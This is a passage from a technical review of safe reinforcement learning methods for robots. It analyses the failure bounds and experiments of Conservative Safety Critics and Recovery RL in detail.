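F is the average number of failures per episode in the previous epoch. Unlike SQRL's fixed threshold, the factor 1 − γ corrects for risks that accumulate across actions. With γ = 0.99, each action gets a hundredth of the total allowance.

With γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, the threshold ε is at most 0.0003, which it reaches only after an epoch without failures. A neural network trained on a few hundred episodes is unlikely to distinguish a risk of 0.0002 from one of 0.0004. The algorithm initially sets F equal to χ, so the first threshold is zero. If the robot then fails in 10% of its episodes, ε becomes −0.0007, and no action with a nonnegative risk estimate can pass.

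Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that if the critic overestimates every risk, the agent could keep rejecting actions and drawing new ones forever, so their implementation stops after 100 draws. Among the actions that pass, it executes the one with the lowest estimate. If none passes, it executes the fallback action, even though that action's estimate is above the threshold. They acknowledge that the safety guarantee therefore does not hold early in training, when the critic is inaccurate, but expect it to hold for most of training.

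In both cases, the agent executes the action with the lowest estimate among up to 100, so overestimating every risk by the same amount would not change its choice. In the pushing example, both estimates are above CSC's threshold, and the agent falls back on the fast push because its estimate is lower. A policy that proposes fast pushes 10% of the time will almost certainly propose at least one in 100 draws. The filter therefore raises the risk from the policy's own 0.063 to 0.45. The every-action version would not help, because it adds the same amount, α, to both estimates.

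The filter also affects the critic's training. The buffer records the actions that the agent executed, but the term that raises risk estimates uses the policy's unfiltered proposals. If the filter keeps rejecting an action, that action becomes rare in the buffer relative to the proposals and its estimate rises further, while the estimates of actions that the filter tends to select fall. If the critic were a table, this would reinforce the filter's existing choices, whether or not they are correct. A neural network trained for a limited number of steps will follow the formula only loosely, so the strength of the effect in practice is uncertain.

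### Experiments with CSC

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC in 2020 on five simulated robot tasks, with episodes of 500 steps and four random seeds for each setting.

| Task | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|
| Steering a point through a maze with traps | Spending a total of 25 steps in traps |
| Steering a car through a maze with traps | Spending a total of 25 steps in traps |
| Pushing an upright block across a table with a robot arm | The block topples |
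| Pushing a block with a robot arm inside a marked area | The block's centre leaves the area |
| Walking with Laikago, a four-legged robot | The robot falls |

Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared CSC with four other methods. One was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected failures at each policy update but does not filter actions. Another was a learning algorithm with no safety measures, and a third used the same algorithm but subtracted 10 points from the reward for each failure. The closest to CSC was Q-ensembles, an adaptation of Leave No Trace that also uses a safety critic, but relies on disagreement among 20 networks instead of a conservative objective. All methods started the walking task with a controller that could already stand. The researchers warn that CSC fails on tasks this difficult without such a controller.

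With χ = 0.03 (the appendix gives 0.05 for the full set of comparisons), CSC had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task reward. CPO and Q-ensembles also eventually reached almost zero failures per episode, but CSC got there much sooner. Its advantage therefore came largely from early training, when the guarantee is least likely to hold, so the theorem can't explain that part of the result. As with SQRL, a likelier explanation is that even a rough critic soon rates the worst actions as risky.

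In a second set of runs, Bharadhwaj and colleagues varied the limit χ. Stricter limits led to fewer failures and slower learning of the task, as intended. Even with χ = 0, the agents failed quite a few times in the first 500 or so episodes, after which the failure rate dropped. The researchers attribute these failures mainly to function approximation error in the critic early in training, which they say their theory cannot account for precisely. They add that a bound on the probability of failure still allows some failures.

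The threshold formula suggests another reading of the result. With χ = 0, ε is never above zero, so an action passes only if its estimated risk is zero or negative. The agent must rely almost entirely on the fallback action, so the experiment mostly tests how well the critic ranks actions. An untrained critic ranks them roughly at random, and making it more pessimistic would not improve the ranking.

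The clearest evidence about the role of conservatism comes from the appendix, where Bharadhwaj and colleagues report that they tried α = 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found nearly the same performance with all three. By the table formula, α = 5 should shift an action's estimated risk a hundred times as much as α = 0.05. If overestimation were the main cause of the low failure rate, a change that large should visibly affect performance.

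One possible reason is that the shift was small throughout. The shift depends on the difference between the policy and the records, and CSC limits how much the policy can change at each update. If most of the records came from recent policies, π/β would be close to 1 and the added term would nearly vanish. The filter could also hide a difference in the general level of the estimates, since the threshold is close to zero and the agent mostly relies on their order. Both explanations suggest that the filter and the penalty in the policy update produced most of CSC's safety benefit. Alternatively, α = 0.05 may already make the critic conservative enough. A run with α = 0 would help decide between these explanations, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues report none.

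The comparison with Q-ensembles is some evidence that the conservative term helps, because that method has a safety critic but no conservative term. However, an ensemble may be a weak baseline. In Kumar and colleagues' offline tests, even the lowest value from 20 networks overestimated the return by thousands of points or more, while conservative Q-learning underestimated it on all three datasets.

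Bharadhwaj and colleagues provide better evidence from a run on the car task. Before training, they put 1,000 recorded steps into the buffer, each marked unsafe if the car was in a trap and safe otherwise. All the methods then failed less often, but CSC improved especially strongly, which they credit to its conservative training. That fits the formula, because the recorded steps did not come from the agent's own policy, and the added term has its largest effect when the data differ from what that policy would produce.

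## The failure bound of Conservative Safety Critics, term by term

CSC's results on five simulated tasks cannot tell a designer how often a different robot will fail. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also offer a proof, which is meant to bound the failure probability of every policy that training produces. Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − ω for a small ω,

V_new ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1 − γ)²

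V_new is the failure probability of the newly updated policy. The table defines the other symbols and lists the settings used in the experiments.

| Symbol | Meaning | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| χ | The designer's limit on the failure probability | 0.03 |
| γ | Discount factor | 0.99 |
| δ | Limit on how far one update can move the policy | 0.01 |
| ζ | Error in the measured failure rate of the old policy | unknown |
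| Δ | How much the critic overestimates the change in risk from the old policy's actions to the new policy's, on average | unknown |
| ε_C | The largest change in risk, in any state, if the agent chose one action with the new policy and then went back to the old one | unknown |

Despite the similar symbol, ε_C is unrelated to the risk threshold ε. The algorithm sets ε, while ε_C depends on the true risks and on how the update changes the policy.

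### From the old policy's risk to the new one's

The agent cannot measure a new policy's risk before running it, so the proof starts from the old policy's risk and bounds the change. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved the inequality for this step. They work with the advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where Q is the exact critic of the old policy and V(s) is its average over the old policy's actions in s. The advantage is positive if an action is riskier than what the old policy would do there on average. The change in risk is then exactly

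V_new − V_old = E[ Σ γ^t·A(s_t,a_t) ]

where the average runs over episodes of the new policy.

In the example of the robot on the ledge, the old policy is the careful one, which stays on the floor, and the new policy is the busy one, which constantly climbs up and down. The careful policy never fails from the floor, so V_old = 0 there. With γ = 0.9, each climb from the floor has an advantage of 0.081. Climbing down has an advantage of zero, because the careful policy would do the same. The busy robot is back on the floor after two steps with probability 0.9, so if a climb t steps ahead is weighted by 0.9^t, the expected number of climbs is 3.69. Multiplying 3.69 by 0.081 gives 0.299, the same value that the recursion gave for the busy policy.

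The formula needs the states that the new policy will visit, but the agent has records only from the old one. Achiam and colleagues therefore average over the old policy's states and add a correction for the difference. In the example, the careful robot is always on the floor, which counts as ten visits, so the estimated change is 0.81 instead of 0.299. The estimate can also miss a danger completely. It would still be 0.81 if the new policy leaned out over the ledge, because the old policy never goes there.

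The correction depends on how much the two policies differ. D is the share of action probability that the update moves from some actions to others, averaged over the states the old policy visits. Different actions lead to different states, and the differences accumulate over the 1/(1 − γ) steps that the discount effectively covers. Achiam and colleagues prove that the two policies' state distributions differ by at most 2γD/(1 − γ). In each state that the estimate weights wrongly, the expected advantage is at most ε_C in size. Summing these errors over an episode multiplies them by another 1/(1 − γ), so the correction is 2γ·ε_C·D/(1 − γ)².

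The careful and busy policies share no actions on the floor, so D = 1. With ε_C = 0.081, the correction is 14.6. The inequality guarantees only that the risk rises by at most 15.4, while the true rise is 0.299.

Real updates are much smaller. Both CPO and CSC impose a limit δ on the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies. KL divergence is another measure of how much their action probabilities differ. A standard inequality gives D ≤ √(δ/2), so the correction becomes √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1 − γ)², the last term of Theorem 1. At δ = 0.01, an update can move at most about 7% of the action probability on average. Some intermediate lines in the CSC appendix omit the factor of ½ under the root, but the final term is correct and agrees with the version of the inequality in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

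### Lemma 1 and the filter

The other three terms come from Lemma 1, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues derive from the filter. An action passes only if

Q̂(s,a) ≤ (1 − γ)·(χ − F)

where F is the average number of failures per episode that the agent last measured. An estimated advantage Â is the estimated risk of an action minus an average risk. As long as that average is not negative, Â is no larger than Q̂, so it also lies below the threshold. Dividing by 1 − γ and moving F to the other side gives F + Â/(1 − γ) ≤ χ for every state and action, and therefore also on average.

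Bharadhwaj and colleagues then replace the two measured quantities with the true ones. The true risk of the old policy exceeds F by at most ζ, and the average estimated advantage exceeds the true one by Δ. The result is Lemma 1:

V_old + E[A(s,a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ)

Here the states come from the old policy and the actions from the new one. The left side is Achiam and colleagues' estimate of the new policy's risk before the correction. Adding the correction to both sides gives Theorem 1.

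Unlike SQRL's theorem, this one allows the critic to be inexact. The critic's error appears in the formula as Δ, which lowers the bound if conservative training makes it positive. Bharadhwaj and colleagues conclude that a large enough α makes Δ cancel the last term, so that every policy's failure probability stays below χ.

### The bound at the published settings

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, √(2δ) is 0.1414, and multiplying by γ/(1 − γ)² = 9,900 gives 1,400. The bound is then

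V_new ≤ 0.03 + ζ − 100·Δ + 1,400·ε_C

The last term exceeds 1 whenever ε_C is above about 0.0007. Unless Δ offsets it, the whole bound then exceeds 1 and does not constrain the failure probability. The ε_C of an actual update is unknown, but the pushing example from the previous section suggests its size. A slow push had a true risk of 0.02 and a fast push 0.45, and the policy pushed fast 10% of the time. Suppose an update raises that share to 14%, which the limit on the KL divergence permits. The robot's risk rises by 0.04 × 0.43 = 0.0172, so ε_C is at least 0.0172 and the last term is at least 24.

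| Case | ε_C | Last term | Δ needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case in the CSC appendix | 2 | 2,800 | 28.0 |
| Largest value possible if all risks lie between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1,400 | 14.0 |
| The update moves at most 7.1% of the action probability in every state | 0.071 | 99 | 0.99 |
| Fast pushes rise from 10% to 14% | 0.0172 | 24 | 0.24 |
| Last term equals 1 | 0.0007 | 1 | 0.01 |

Bharadhwaj and colleagues analyze the worst case themselves. They note that nobody can calculate ε_C before the update, so they use its trivial limit of 2 and derive the condition Δ > 2√(2δ)·γ/(1 − γ) + (1 − γ)·ζ. They don't evaluate it numerically, but with their settings it requires Δ to exceed 28. However, they also cap the critic's values at 1. If both the estimates and the true risks lie between 0 and 1, no estimate is off by more than 1, so Δ, a difference between two such errors, cannot exceed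 2.

The limit on the update reduces Δ much further. Δ can be positive only if the new policy chooses different actions from the old one, and the update moves at most 7.1% of the action probability on average. Moving probability between actions can change the critic's error by at most 2, from −1 to +1. Δ is therefore at most 0.141, which is too small for any of the first four rows. A smaller δ does not help, because it reduces the possible Δ and the last term by the same factor. For any δ, the overestimate can cancel the last term only if ε_C is below (1 − γ)/γ, or about 0.01.

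The appendix also gives a formula for the minimum α. It divides by a measure of how much the current policy differs from the previous one, which is about 0.02 if the last update changed the policy as much as allowed. In that case, and without sampling error, α must exceed about 1,400, but the experiments used 0.5. A larger α would not fix the bound, because the cap on the critic limits Δ regardless of α.

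Other methods with the same term have the same weakness. Achiam and colleagues derived an update with a strict guarantee but found its penalty for changing the policy "quite steep" when γ is close to 1, so they replaced the penalty with the limit δ to allow larger steps. With their settings, γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, the factor in front of ε_C is about 5,600. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) extends the bound to the probability that total costs exceed a limit. This bound also loosens as γ approaches 1 unless δ shrinks correspondingly, as the paper acknowledges. For CSC, reducing the last term to 0.03 in the worst case would require δ ≈ 10⁻¹², ten billion times smaller than the published setting.

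A loose bound doesn't make a method unsafe. Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots in 2017, and it kept the measured costs close to their limits. They added a safety margin to the costs instead of relying on the theorem, and found that the margin made up for almost all of the remaining error. In most tasks, the margin was a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within a few steps. Theorem 1 doesn't explain CSC's low failure rates either.

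### A simpler bound and the accuracy it requires

If every action the robot executes passes the filter, a shorter argument avoids the last term. Let the new policy be the filtered policy the robot runs in this epoch, and let the old policy be the one that produced F. If the critic is exact for the old policy, every action that passes has an advantage of at most ε = (1 − γ)(χ − F). By the exact formula, the risk rises by at most ε/(1 − γ) = χ − F, so the new policy's risk is at most χ + ζ. This argument needs neither ε_C nor a limit on the size of the update, because the filter checks actions in the states that the new policy visits. Bharadhwaj and colleagues lose this benefit when they average the inequality over the old policy's states.

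By the shorter argument, if the critic underestimates the risk of executed actions by up to e, the bound rises by e/(1 − γ), which is 100·e when γ = 0.99. An error of 0.0003 doubles the permitted risk from 0.03 to 0.06, and an error of 0.01 pushes the bound above 1, so it guarantees nothing. The bound depends on the largest error, but the critic's training loss controls only an average.

The threshold, at most 0.0003, requires the same precision. It would be a strict test if the critic were exact. Even a certain failure on the last of an episode's 500 steps has a discounted value of 0.0066, 22 times the threshold, so an action that passes would have less than a 5% probability of leading to failure within 500 steps. But showing from trials alone, with 95% confidence, that a single action's risk is below 0.0003 would take about 10,000 trials without a failure. A neural network can pool evidence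 from similar states, but its training does not ensure that the pooled estimate is accurate to the fourth decimal place.

Conservative training makes such precision harder to reach. By the table formula from the previous section, with α = 0.5, it raises an action's estimate by 0.0003 when the policy takes the action 0.06% more often, in relative terms, than it appears in the records. That is enough to make even a perfectly safe action fail the test. If the policy instead takes an action 0.06% less often, the action could pass with twice the permitted risk.

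### Where the proof breaks down

Lemma 1 requires the filter's inequality to hold "for all (s,a)", but the fallback action violates it. This can happen outside rare emergencies, because the threshold is negative whenever F exceeds χ. With χ = 0.03, a single failure in an epoch of 33 episodes or fewer makes the threshold negative. Even an exact critic would then reject every action, so the lemma's first line would be false at every step of the epoch and the proof would not apply.

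Another problem is that the filter screens actions the old policy proposes during data collection, while the lemma averages over actions of the new policy, which the agent has not yet run. If the update raises the share of fast pushes from 10% to 14%, the filter's earlier decisions do not limit the added risk.

Lemma 1 could also be proved another way, because the same inequality appears as a constraint in CSC's policy update. If each update satisfied the constraint exactly, the proof would not need the filter. But CSC enforces the constraint through a penalty whose weight adjusts gradually, and after each update it checks only that the KL divergence is within its limit. Achiam and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that such penalty methods guarantee the constraint only once training has converged. In their experiments, a method of this kind often overshot or undershot the constraint limit during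 training. Their own method, CPO, recomputes the weight at each update and then checks the estimated constraint, which is closer to what Lemma 1 requires.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues take Δ to be positive because conservative Q-learning overestimates risk. But Kumar and colleagues' theorem concerns the average risk under one policy, while Δ is the difference between two overestimates, one for the new policy's actions and one for the old policy's. If the critic overestimates every action by the same amount, Δ is zero. Δ can also be negative, even when the critic overestimates risk on average. In the pushing example, the CSC critic estimated the risk as 0.42 for a slow push and 0.05 for a fast one. When the share of fast pushes rises from 10% to 14%, the estimated risk falls by 0.04 × 0.37 = 0.0148 while the true risk rises by 0.0172. Δ is then −0.032, so the term −Δ/(1 − γ) adds 3.2 to the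 bound. The update would also treat the more dangerous policy as the safer one.

Theorem 1 gives the sampling error ζ as proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of samples. The error of an average normally shrinks with 1/√N, the form Bharadhwaj and colleagues use in the proof of Theorem 3. This slower rate matters when failure probabilities are small. If the true failure rate is 3%, the standard error after 100 episodes is 1.7 percentage points, more than half of the limit. Reducing it to 0.3 points takes about 3,200 episodes. Tangri and Calliess similarly conclude that estimates for constraints based on a yes-or-no failure signal become unstable as the permitted probability shrinks.

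Part of ζ may not shrink as the robot collects more episodes. The critic's targets use actions that the policy proposes without the filter, but F counts failures with the filter on, so F is lower than the unfiltered policy's risk if the filter prevents many failures. The theorem bounds the unfiltered policy's risk, but the robot runs that policy through the filter, which raised the risk from 0.063 to 0.45 in the earlier pushing example.

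Finally, Conservative Safety Critics defines V_new as the undiscounted probability of failing at any time in the episode, but the inequality from CPO applies to discounted costs. As with SQRL, discounting gives late failures little weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that always falls at step 350 of 500 has a discounted failure probability of 0.0297 and would satisfy a bound of 0.03.

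### The guarantee early in training

In Appendix A.4 of the CSC paper, Bharadhwaj and colleagues admit that the guarantee fails early in training, while the critic is still wrong, but reply that in their experiments it holds for most of the training process. They also observe that a larger α could in principle increase Δ without limit, and that such a cautious critic would stop the agent from acting. Their own cap on the critic prevents this unlimited increase. Excessive caution has remained a practical concern for such critics. *Safe But Not Sorry*, by Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, describes overly conservative policies as a common result of safe exploration methods and proposes adjusting a critic's conservatism according to its uncertainty.

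The measured failure rates fell below their limits after roughly 500 episodes, but this does not show that the theorem began to apply at that point. Bharadhwaj and colleagues report no measurements of Δ, ζ or ε_C. Even with an exact critic, for which Δ is zero, the bound would be 0.03 + ζ + 1,400·ε_C, which is vacuous for all but the smallest updates. The appendix presents the violation as a temporary result of an inaccurate critic, but at the published settings the last term is too large throughout training.

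### Theorem 3 and the total number of failures

Theorem 3 concerns the total number of failures during training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues conclude that if the designer lowers the limit χ in proportion to 1/√t, where t counts the policy updates, the number of failures in T steps grows no faster than √(|S||A|T). Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of possible states and actions. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the number of failures per step would approach zero.

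The proof sums the bound of Theorem 1 over all updates. After k updates, the limits sum to at most a constant times √k. To sum the sampling errors, Bharadhwaj and colleagues count how often the agent has taken each action in each state, which gives a total proportional to √(|S||A|T). They then drop the two remaining terms, −Δ/(1 − γ) and the correction with ε_C. Dropping them is valid only if the overestimates, summed over all updates, are large enough to cancel the corrections, a condition the theorem does not state. Otherwise each update can add as much as 1,400·ε_C, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of updates. An update like the one with the fast pushes would add at least 20 failures to the bound, even though an episode can contain only one.

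Counting visits makes sense if the agent returns to the same states. A robot with continuous joint angles practically never does, and its |S| is infinite. Dividing the angles into a grid makes |S| finite but enormous. With ten state variables, ten values for each and ten possible actions, there are 10¹¹ state-action combinations. For a million steps, the formula gives a bound of about 316 million failures, leaving constants aside. The bound falls below one failure per step only after 10¹¹ steps, or 200 million full-length episodes.

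The visit counts also measure the wrong quantity. ζ is the error in F, which the agent calculates from the previous epoch's episodes alone, so visits made under older policies do not reduce ζ. The proof assumes one episode per update, so F can only be 0 or 1. If the policy's true failure probability is 3%, the error is 0.03 after a safe episode and 0.97 after a failure. With χ = 0.03, the threshold after a failure would be −0.0097, and the agent would have to use its fallback action for the whole next episode. Bharadhwaj and colleagues kept χ fixed during each run, so their experiments do not test Theorem 3.

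## Recovery RL: handing control to a second policy

Unlike SQRL and Conservative Safety Critics, Recovery RL has no theorem about its failure probability. In those two earlier methods, a single policy has to earn reward and keep its estimated risk low, and these aims often conflict. Recovery RL's main idea is to split them between two policies. The task policy trains on reward alone and leaves safety to the recovery policy.

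### From recorded violations to a switch

Training begins with a set of recorded steps that includes violations. The records don't have to show the task itself, so a person can cause the accidents under controlled supervision. In the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent at random points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In another task, where a gripper has to lift a red block without toppling the blocks around it, they guided the gripper toward the red block and added random noise to its movements once it was close. Of the 20,000 steps they recorded for this task, 363 contain a violation.

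The critic trains on these records before the agent takes its first step. Recovery RL trains two copies of the critic and uses the higher estimate. This guards against underestimates that only one copy makes, but both copies learn from the same records, so they are likely to share any error caused by missing data.

The critic is meant to estimate the risk of the composite policy that the robot runs, which combines the task policy, the switch and the recovery policy. This avoids one weakness of SQRL's proof, where the critic could be exact for a policy that the robot had stopped using. During pre-training, however, the task policy has not learned anything yet, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) argues that the critic therefore starts out overestimating risk.

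The critic and the threshold divide all pairs of a state and an action into two sets. The safe set contains the pairs with Q̂(s,a) ≤ ε, and the recovery set contains the rest. At each step, the agent executes

a = a_task if Q̂(s,a_task) ≤ ε, and a_rec otherwise,

where a_task is the task policy's proposal and a_rec the recovery policy's. Because the sets contain pairs and not just states, the switch can block a dangerous action while the robot is still in a safe state.

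### One time step

Thananjeyan and colleagues used γ = 0.75 and ε = 0.25 for the block task with a model-free recovery policy. Suppose the gripper is next to the red block and the task policy proposes moving straight in. The two copies of the critic estimate the risk at 0.31 and 0.38. The agent uses the higher estimate, which exceeds the threshold of 0.25, so the recovery policy takes over and backs the gripper away, which has an estimated risk of 0.12. No block topples, and the reward is −1, as it is at every step until the gripper has lifted the block. The agent then stores the step twice.

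| Buffer | Stored action | Stored outcome | What trains on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task buffer | Move straight in (proposed) | Next state, reward −1 | Task policy |
| Recovery buffer | Back off (executed) | Next state, failure signal 0 | Critic and recovery policy |

The first row is deliberately relabelled with an action that the robot never carried out. If the task buffer stored the executed action instead, the task policy would learn nothing about its own proposal and might keep making it. With the relabelled record, it learns that proposing to move straight in gets the gripper moved back. For the task policy, the recovery policy is part of the environment and changes the effects of some actions.

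*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) calls the relabelling coherent for off-policy Q-learning, which Recovery RL uses, but argues that it biases on-policy methods, which update a policy only from its own latest episodes. This limits the original suggestion that any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the task policy.

After each step, the critic trains on a batch from the recovery buffer, which also contains the offline records. If the next action of the composite policy has an estimated risk of 0.08, the target for backing off is 0 + 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.06, and training lowers the estimate from 0.12 toward that value. The estimate for moving straight in gets no new target, because the robot did not take that action. If that estimate is a false alarm, it can change only through records of similar actions. If the critic instead underestimates the risk, the robot can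 try the action, and the resulting accidents eventually correct the critic. Control returns to the task policy as soon as one of its proposals passes the check.

*SafeRL-Kit* (2022), which re-implemented the method for simulated driving, also stores both actions. During a warm-up stage, its critic trains but does not yet trigger recovery, so it does not protect the car.

### Two recovery policies and one critic

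Thananjeyan and colleagues built two kinds of recovery policy. The model-free one is a neural network that maps each state to an action. They trained it by gradient descent on Q̂(s,π_rec(s)) to lower the estimated risk of its actions. They made it deterministic because they did not want it to explore widely near danger.

The model-based recovery policy learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, and plans with those predictions. Each time it has control, it samples 400 action sequences, predicts where they lead, and scores each by summing the critic's estimates along the way. It keeps the best 40, samples new sequences near them, and repeats this for five rounds. The robot executes the first action of the resulting plan, and the policy plans again at the next step if it still has control. In the experiments, plans were 5 to 15 steps long. For most tasks, the planner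 used an ensemble of five prediction networks. For tasks with camera images, it predicted a compressed representation of the image.

Both kinds of recovery policy choose actions to minimise the same Q̂ that determines when they take over. An error in the critic can therefore cause harm both by mistiming the takeover and by misguiding the recovery. Suppose that another block stands to the left of the gripper, in an area that the offline data barely covers.

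| Action | True risk | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Move straight in | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Back off | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Slide left | 0.60 | 0.02 |

If the task policy proposes sliding left, the switch lets this dangerous action through. If the task policy proposes moving straight in, the switch correctly blocks it, but a model-free recovery policy that has fully minimised the estimate then slides left, raising the risk from 0.40 to 0.60. SQRL's fallback action has a similar weakness, but SQRL chooses it from a handful of the task policy's own proposals. A recovery policy searches all possible actions for the lowest estimate, so it is more likely to find the critic's worst underestimates.

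Planning can help in this example. Suppose the dynamics model predicts that sliding left will press the gripper against the other block, and the critic correctly gives high estimates of 0.7 and 0.8 for the next two steps. The total for sliding left is then 1.52. Backing off, followed by two steps at 0.10 and 0.08, totals 0.30, so the planner chooses to back off. One wrong estimate does less damage because the planner uses the critic's estimates at several predicted states. But if the critic is wrong throughout the region, or the model doesn't predict the contact, the planner slides left too. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that model-based recovery did much better on the block tasks because it can compensate for critic errors.

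Later methods also use the critic both to trigger recovery and to train the recovery policy. *MESA* (2021) does this with a critic that it adapts to changed dynamics. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) first trains the critic to convergence and then trains a recovery policy to minimise the critic's estimate, so the policy is trained on whatever errors remain in that estimate. Shithil and Liu use the critic's uncertainty only to trigger recovery, and they reward the recovery policy with −Q̂ however uncertain the estimate is. They keep the policy close to its human demonstrations, which gives it less freedom to choose unfamiliar actions with misleadingly low estimates.

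### What the safety claim requires

Thananjeyan and colleagues claim in a single sentence that recovery will "shield the agent from regions in which constraint violations are likely" if Q̂ is correct and executing the recovery policy reduces the value of Q̂. They consider this central safety claim easy to see, give no proof, and list formal guarantees as future work.

The second condition must mean that the recovery action has a lower value than the action it replaces. It cannot mean that the value falls from one step to the next on average, because in any state without a violation, the recursion sets the exact value of the executed action to γ times the average value at the next step. The next step's average is therefore higher by a factor of 1/γ. If backing off has an exact value of 0.12 and γ is 0.75, the values at the next step average 0.16. The gripper usually gets clear of the blocks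 and the value drops, but the few cases in which a block topples count as 1 and raise the average.

On that reading, the two conditions are not enough. If the task policy proposes an action with a true risk of 0.9 and the best available recovery action has a risk of 0.8, the critic is correct and recovery reduces the value, but the robot will most likely fail. In most tasks with violations, the recovery policy was already in control when they occurred. Recovery can also fail without a critic. Daneshmand and colleagues gave control to a ready-made recovery controller whenever a simulated robot left a region the designer had marked as safe. On Ant, a four-legged robot, 8.7% of these interventions ended in a fall.

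The claim could be proved if the second condition were strengthened to require that the recovery policy's action have a true risk of at most ε whenever it takes over. If the critic is also exact for the composite policy, every action the robot executes has a risk of at most ε, and so does the composite policy from every state it reaches. The same argument repairs SQRL's Lemma 1, and it has the same circularity problem here.

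As with SQRL, the repaired claim would still limit only a discounted probability. In the maze task, where γ is 0.5 and ε is 0.15, even an exact critic would not trigger recovery when a collision is certain to happen three steps later.

The supplement contains another theoretical argument, but it concerns reward. If the switch and the recovery policy stay fixed after pre-training, the task policy faces an ordinary, unchanging environment, so the usual results about learning apply to it. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that the switch and the recovery policy keep changing, even within an episode.

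### The comparison with a model-based controller

Thananjeyan and colleagues also compare Recovery RL with a method that, unlike theirs, has a safety proof. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes this method, which lets a learning algorithm control a robot freely except where a safe controller has to step in. Thananjeyan and colleagues say that the proof depends on two assumptions, known dynamics and a robust invariant safe set, and that Recovery RL would have similar properties under the same assumptions.

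"Known dynamics" is a slight simplification, because Fisac and colleagues assume a known model plus an unknown disturbance, such as wind, with a known bound at each state. A set of states is robust controlled invariant if some controller can keep the robot inside it forever despite any disturbance within the bound. The safe set is the largest such set that contains no failure states.

Fisac and colleagues treat safety as a game between the controller and the disturbance. They compute a safety function V(x), the smallest margin to failure the robot will ever have if it starts in state x and both sides play optimally. For a drone that must not hit the ground, V = 0.3 metres means that the best controller can keep it at least 0.3 metres up in the worst wind the model allows. The learning algorithm acts while V is positive. When V reaches zero, the safe controller takes over and tries to increase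 V as fast as possible.

As in Recovery RL, one function determines both the trigger and the override. The guarantee also depends on that function being correct, but Fisac and colleagues trace this requirement back to the disturbance bound. They prove that the safe controller can keep V from falling below some level, such as 0.3, if the bound holds at every state where V equals that level, even if it fails elsewhere. The robot can check the bound against its measured movements, and their full method intervenes early when the measurements cast doubt on the bound.

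In one demonstration, a small drone learned to fly a vertical path near the ground without crashing. The experimenters then switched on a fan that the model did not account for. The version that checked its bound kept away from the affected region, but the version without the check could hit the ground because the assumption behind its safety proof was now false.

To give Recovery RL the same kind of guarantee, one would set γ = 1 and ε = 0. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that this turns their problem into one of robust control. An action would then count as safe only if its probability of ever leading to failure were exactly zero, and the recovery policy would have to find such an action in every state of the safe set. But their critic network's output layer produces values strictly between 0 and 1, so no action would pass and the recovery policy would always be in control.

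The remark is therefore correct only in a limited sense. Given a known model and a verified safe set, switching to a controller that keeps the robot in that set is safe. Recovery RL is meant for cases in which neither is available, such as robots that rely on camera images. Fisac and colleagues' guarantee is hard to obtain in those cases because their computations scale poorly with the number of state variables.

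### Experiments with Recovery RL

The main results are from the May 2021 revision of the paper. They cover six simulated tasks, each run with ten random seeds, and one task on a da Vinci surgical robot, run with three seeds. Using only camera images, the robot had to bring the tip of an arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching plastic obstacles. The table shows the offline data and the settings for model-free recovery.

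| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with a violation | γ | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Lifting a block | 20,000 | 363 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

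Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL in simulation with five earlier safe learning methods, including SQRL, and with an agent that ignored safety. Their measure was the number of task successes plus 1, divided by the number of violations plus 1. By this ratio, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation and 3 times better on the robot. The robot comparison included only the agent that ignored safety and one method that adds an adjustable penalty for risk.

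Readers cannot tell from the ratio how many accidents happened. An agent with 400 successes and 1 violation scores 200.5, and one with 400 successes and 39 violations scores 10, a twentyfold difference. With the same 400 successes, going from 19 violations to 399 also lowers the score twentyfold. An agent that never moves scores 1, the same as an agent with 400 successes and 400 violations. When violations are rare, a single accident can change the ratio a lot, and going from 0 violations to 1 halves it.

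In the supplement's plots of successes and violations, Recovery RL was among the safest methods on every task, and wherever another method had fewer violations, Recovery RL had more successes. Its success rate was similar to or better than that of the next best method on every simulated task except the one with the moving arm. These counts exclude violations in the offline data and accidents in the trial runs that the researchers used to tune every method for the best ratio of successes to violations. A designer tuning a method on a real robot would have to accept those accidents too.

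The reported advantage changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier preprint with three seeds per task, Thananjeyan and colleagues reported gains of 2 to 80 times in simulation. The top of that range later fell to 20, as one would expect of a ratio that depends on a few rare events, though they also changed the threshold for one of the navigation tasks. The preprint reported a gain of 12 times on the surgical robot, but for a different task, in which the arm had to stay out of an invisible zone.

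### Which parts matter

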